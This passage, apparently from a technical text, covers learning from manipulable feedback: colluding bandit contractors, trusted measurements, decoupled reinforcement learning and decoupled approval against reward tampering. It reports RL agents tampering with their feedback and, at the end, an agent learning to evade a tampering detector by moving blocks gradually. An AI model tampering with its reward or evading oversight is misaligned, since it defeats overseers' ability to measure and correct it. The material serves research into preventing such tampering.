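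Suppose one contractor can produce 1 per round and the other 0.8. If they compete, the better one passes on slightly more than 0.8 to the learner, gets almost all the work and keeps about 0.2 per round. If both pass on nothing, a learner that treats them equally gives each half the work, so they keep 0.5 and 0.4 per round on average. Both contractors then keep more than they would by competing, and the learner gets nothing.

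Braverman and colleagues prove that this can happen to every algorithm with low regret against adversarial rewards. For some problems, the contractors have strategies that make the learner's average income per round go to zero, and no contractor can gain much by deviating from them. If the contractors can see how much the others pass on, the income can be exactly zero. The regret guarantee still holds, because regret compares the learner's income with that of the best fixed option, given the rewards the contractors actually passed on. If every contractor passes on nothing, regret is zero.

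The remedy is a mechanism in which the learner first asks each contractor for its average reward and pays it according to a formula that makes an accurate answer the most profitable. The learner then hires the contractor with the highest average and demands the second-highest average in every round. If the contractor pays less, the learner stops hiring it. In the example, the learner receives about 0.8 per round, or 8,000 over 10,000 rounds, minus terms that grow more slowly than $T$. No other mechanism can guarantee more than the second-highest average in the worst case.

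The guarantee requires that contractors know their own averages and care about what they keep. It fails if the averages change over time, because contractors report them only at the start. The mechanism also lets a contractor pass on more in a round than it earned in that round. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) studies the case where contractors cannot do this.

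These incentives are nearly the reverse of those in the restaurant example, where a candidate gives up something to get selected more often. A learner that expects inflation can correct for it by taking more measurements, but if it faces collusion, it has to change what the candidates gain from cooperating. Neither result applies when the candidate is a temperature setting, because a setting doesn't respond to incentives.

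### Measurements beyond the system's influence

The most direct remedy is a measurement that the candidate cannot affect, such as a count by hand in another room. Suppose two candidates are worth 0.6 and 0.4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. After $n$ trusted measurements of each, the probability that the averages rank them wrongly is at most

$$\tfrac12\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\Delta^2}{4s^2}\Big),$$

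where $\Delta$ is the gap between the true values. With five measurements of each, this is 0.34%, and the exact probability for normal noise is about 0.08%.

No number of influenced scores is enough to establish which candidate is better, because the learner still loses at least 1,200 over 10,000 rounds in one of the impossibility argument's two cases. With ten trusted measurements at the start, the expected regret is below 8 in either case. Measuring the worse candidate five times adds 1 or 1.5 to the regret, and the rest of the bound covers the possibility that the trusted measurements rank the candidates wrongly.

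Smaller gaps require many more trusted measurements. For a gap of 0.02, the learner needs 500 per candidate instead of 5. Having more candidates also increases the number needed. With 1,000 candidates, a gap of 0.2 between the best and the rest, and the same 0.34% limit on the probability of error, each candidate needs 12 measurements, or 12,000 in total. The engineer could use the ordinary scores to select ten candidates for the trusted test, but this would exclude the best candidate if ten or more others had scores inflated above its own.

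A kernel can make one trusted measurement useful for several candidates if the influence is also smooth. A hand count at 261 degrees would show that the lens adds 0.37 to the score there. Suppose the influence has an RKHS norm of at most 0.5 under the engineer's kernel. It can then change by at most 0.05 over 2 degrees, so it is at least 0.32 at 259 degrees. A score of 0.97 at 259 degrees would therefore mean a true share of at most 0.65. This inference fails if the influence begins abruptly.

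The trusted measurement also has to measure the right quantity. If hot plastic develops internal cracks that neither the counter nor a person can see, the hand count also misleadingly favours the hot settings, even though the machine cannot affect it.

### Judging a state from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues (2017) show that a learner may not need to know which measurements to trust. In what they call decoupled reinforcement learning, an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. They assume that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the information concerns. A robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower would receive false information about every room while there, but correct information elsewhere.

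Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and from each state the agent observes a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. Both values must be right, because a wrong value would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent would observe each state's reward only while in that state, so it could not exclude true rewards of 0 and 0, or of 1 and 1.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn all true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states when at most $q$ are corrupt. With $q = 2$, observations from five different states are enough, since at least three are correct and a majority vote gives the right answer. The theorem also requires that the agent can reach every state. Once the agent knows the rewards, it can use a standard algorithm to achieve sublinear regret.

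The time needed for learning is bounded by $4D|A|^{2D}|S|^3$ steps, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $D$ is the number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. With $D = 2$, 4 actions and 10 states, the bound is about 2 million steps. It is this large because in the proof the agent wanders at random until it has made every observation. An engineer who can choose each observation would need far fewer steps.

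Sources of such information could include stories about good and bad outcomes, and occasional careful evaluations by a person. Everitt and colleagues consider both safer than learning from a supervisor's actions. The guarantee fails if all sources share an error. For example, if an evaluator always overrates shiny parts, a majority vote over evaluations from different vantage points will not correct the mistake.

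### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, combine cancelling a common bias with rating an action drawn separately from the one the agent carries out. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. The learning algorithm uses the rating only to judge the action the supervisor was asked about.

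Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between an honest action, which the supervisor rates 0.6, and a tampering action, which the supervisor rates 0.4. Tampering adds 3 to any rating the agent receives in that step. If the agent asks about the action it carries out, it receives 0.6 for honesty and 3.4 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If it instead draws the action it asks about independently of the one it carries out, half of all ratings contain the extra 3, whichever action they concern. The average ratings are then 2.1 for the honest action and 1.9 for the tampering one, which preserves the difference of 0.2 between the supervisor's ratings.

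Uesato and colleagues prove that when tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action, it does not change the expected update of a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. For a version of Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, they prove that the differences between the estimates converge to the differences between the true ratings. Neither result bounds the regret after a given number of rounds.

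The experiments tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The agent could change its feedback by pushing the movable blocks that stored it. The table shows the results on the main task.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
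| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not change | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval produced most of the improvement. The ratings already covered an action's long-term consequences, so the agent optimised only the current step and gained nothing by preparing to tamper later. Decoupling then reduced the remaining tampering by half or more, and with policy gradients it brought the rate down to that of an agent with secure feedback. Each figure is an average over two training runs.

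The supervisor in these tests was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so its ratings were more reliable than a person's would be. The theory also assumes that the supervisor can foresee an action's consequences and that the effect of tampering does not depend on the question. If the tampering action in the example added 3 only to ratings of tampering, the averages would be 0.6 for honesty and 1.9 for tampering, and the agent would learn to tamper.

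The penalty for detected tampering failed, even though the detector caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.
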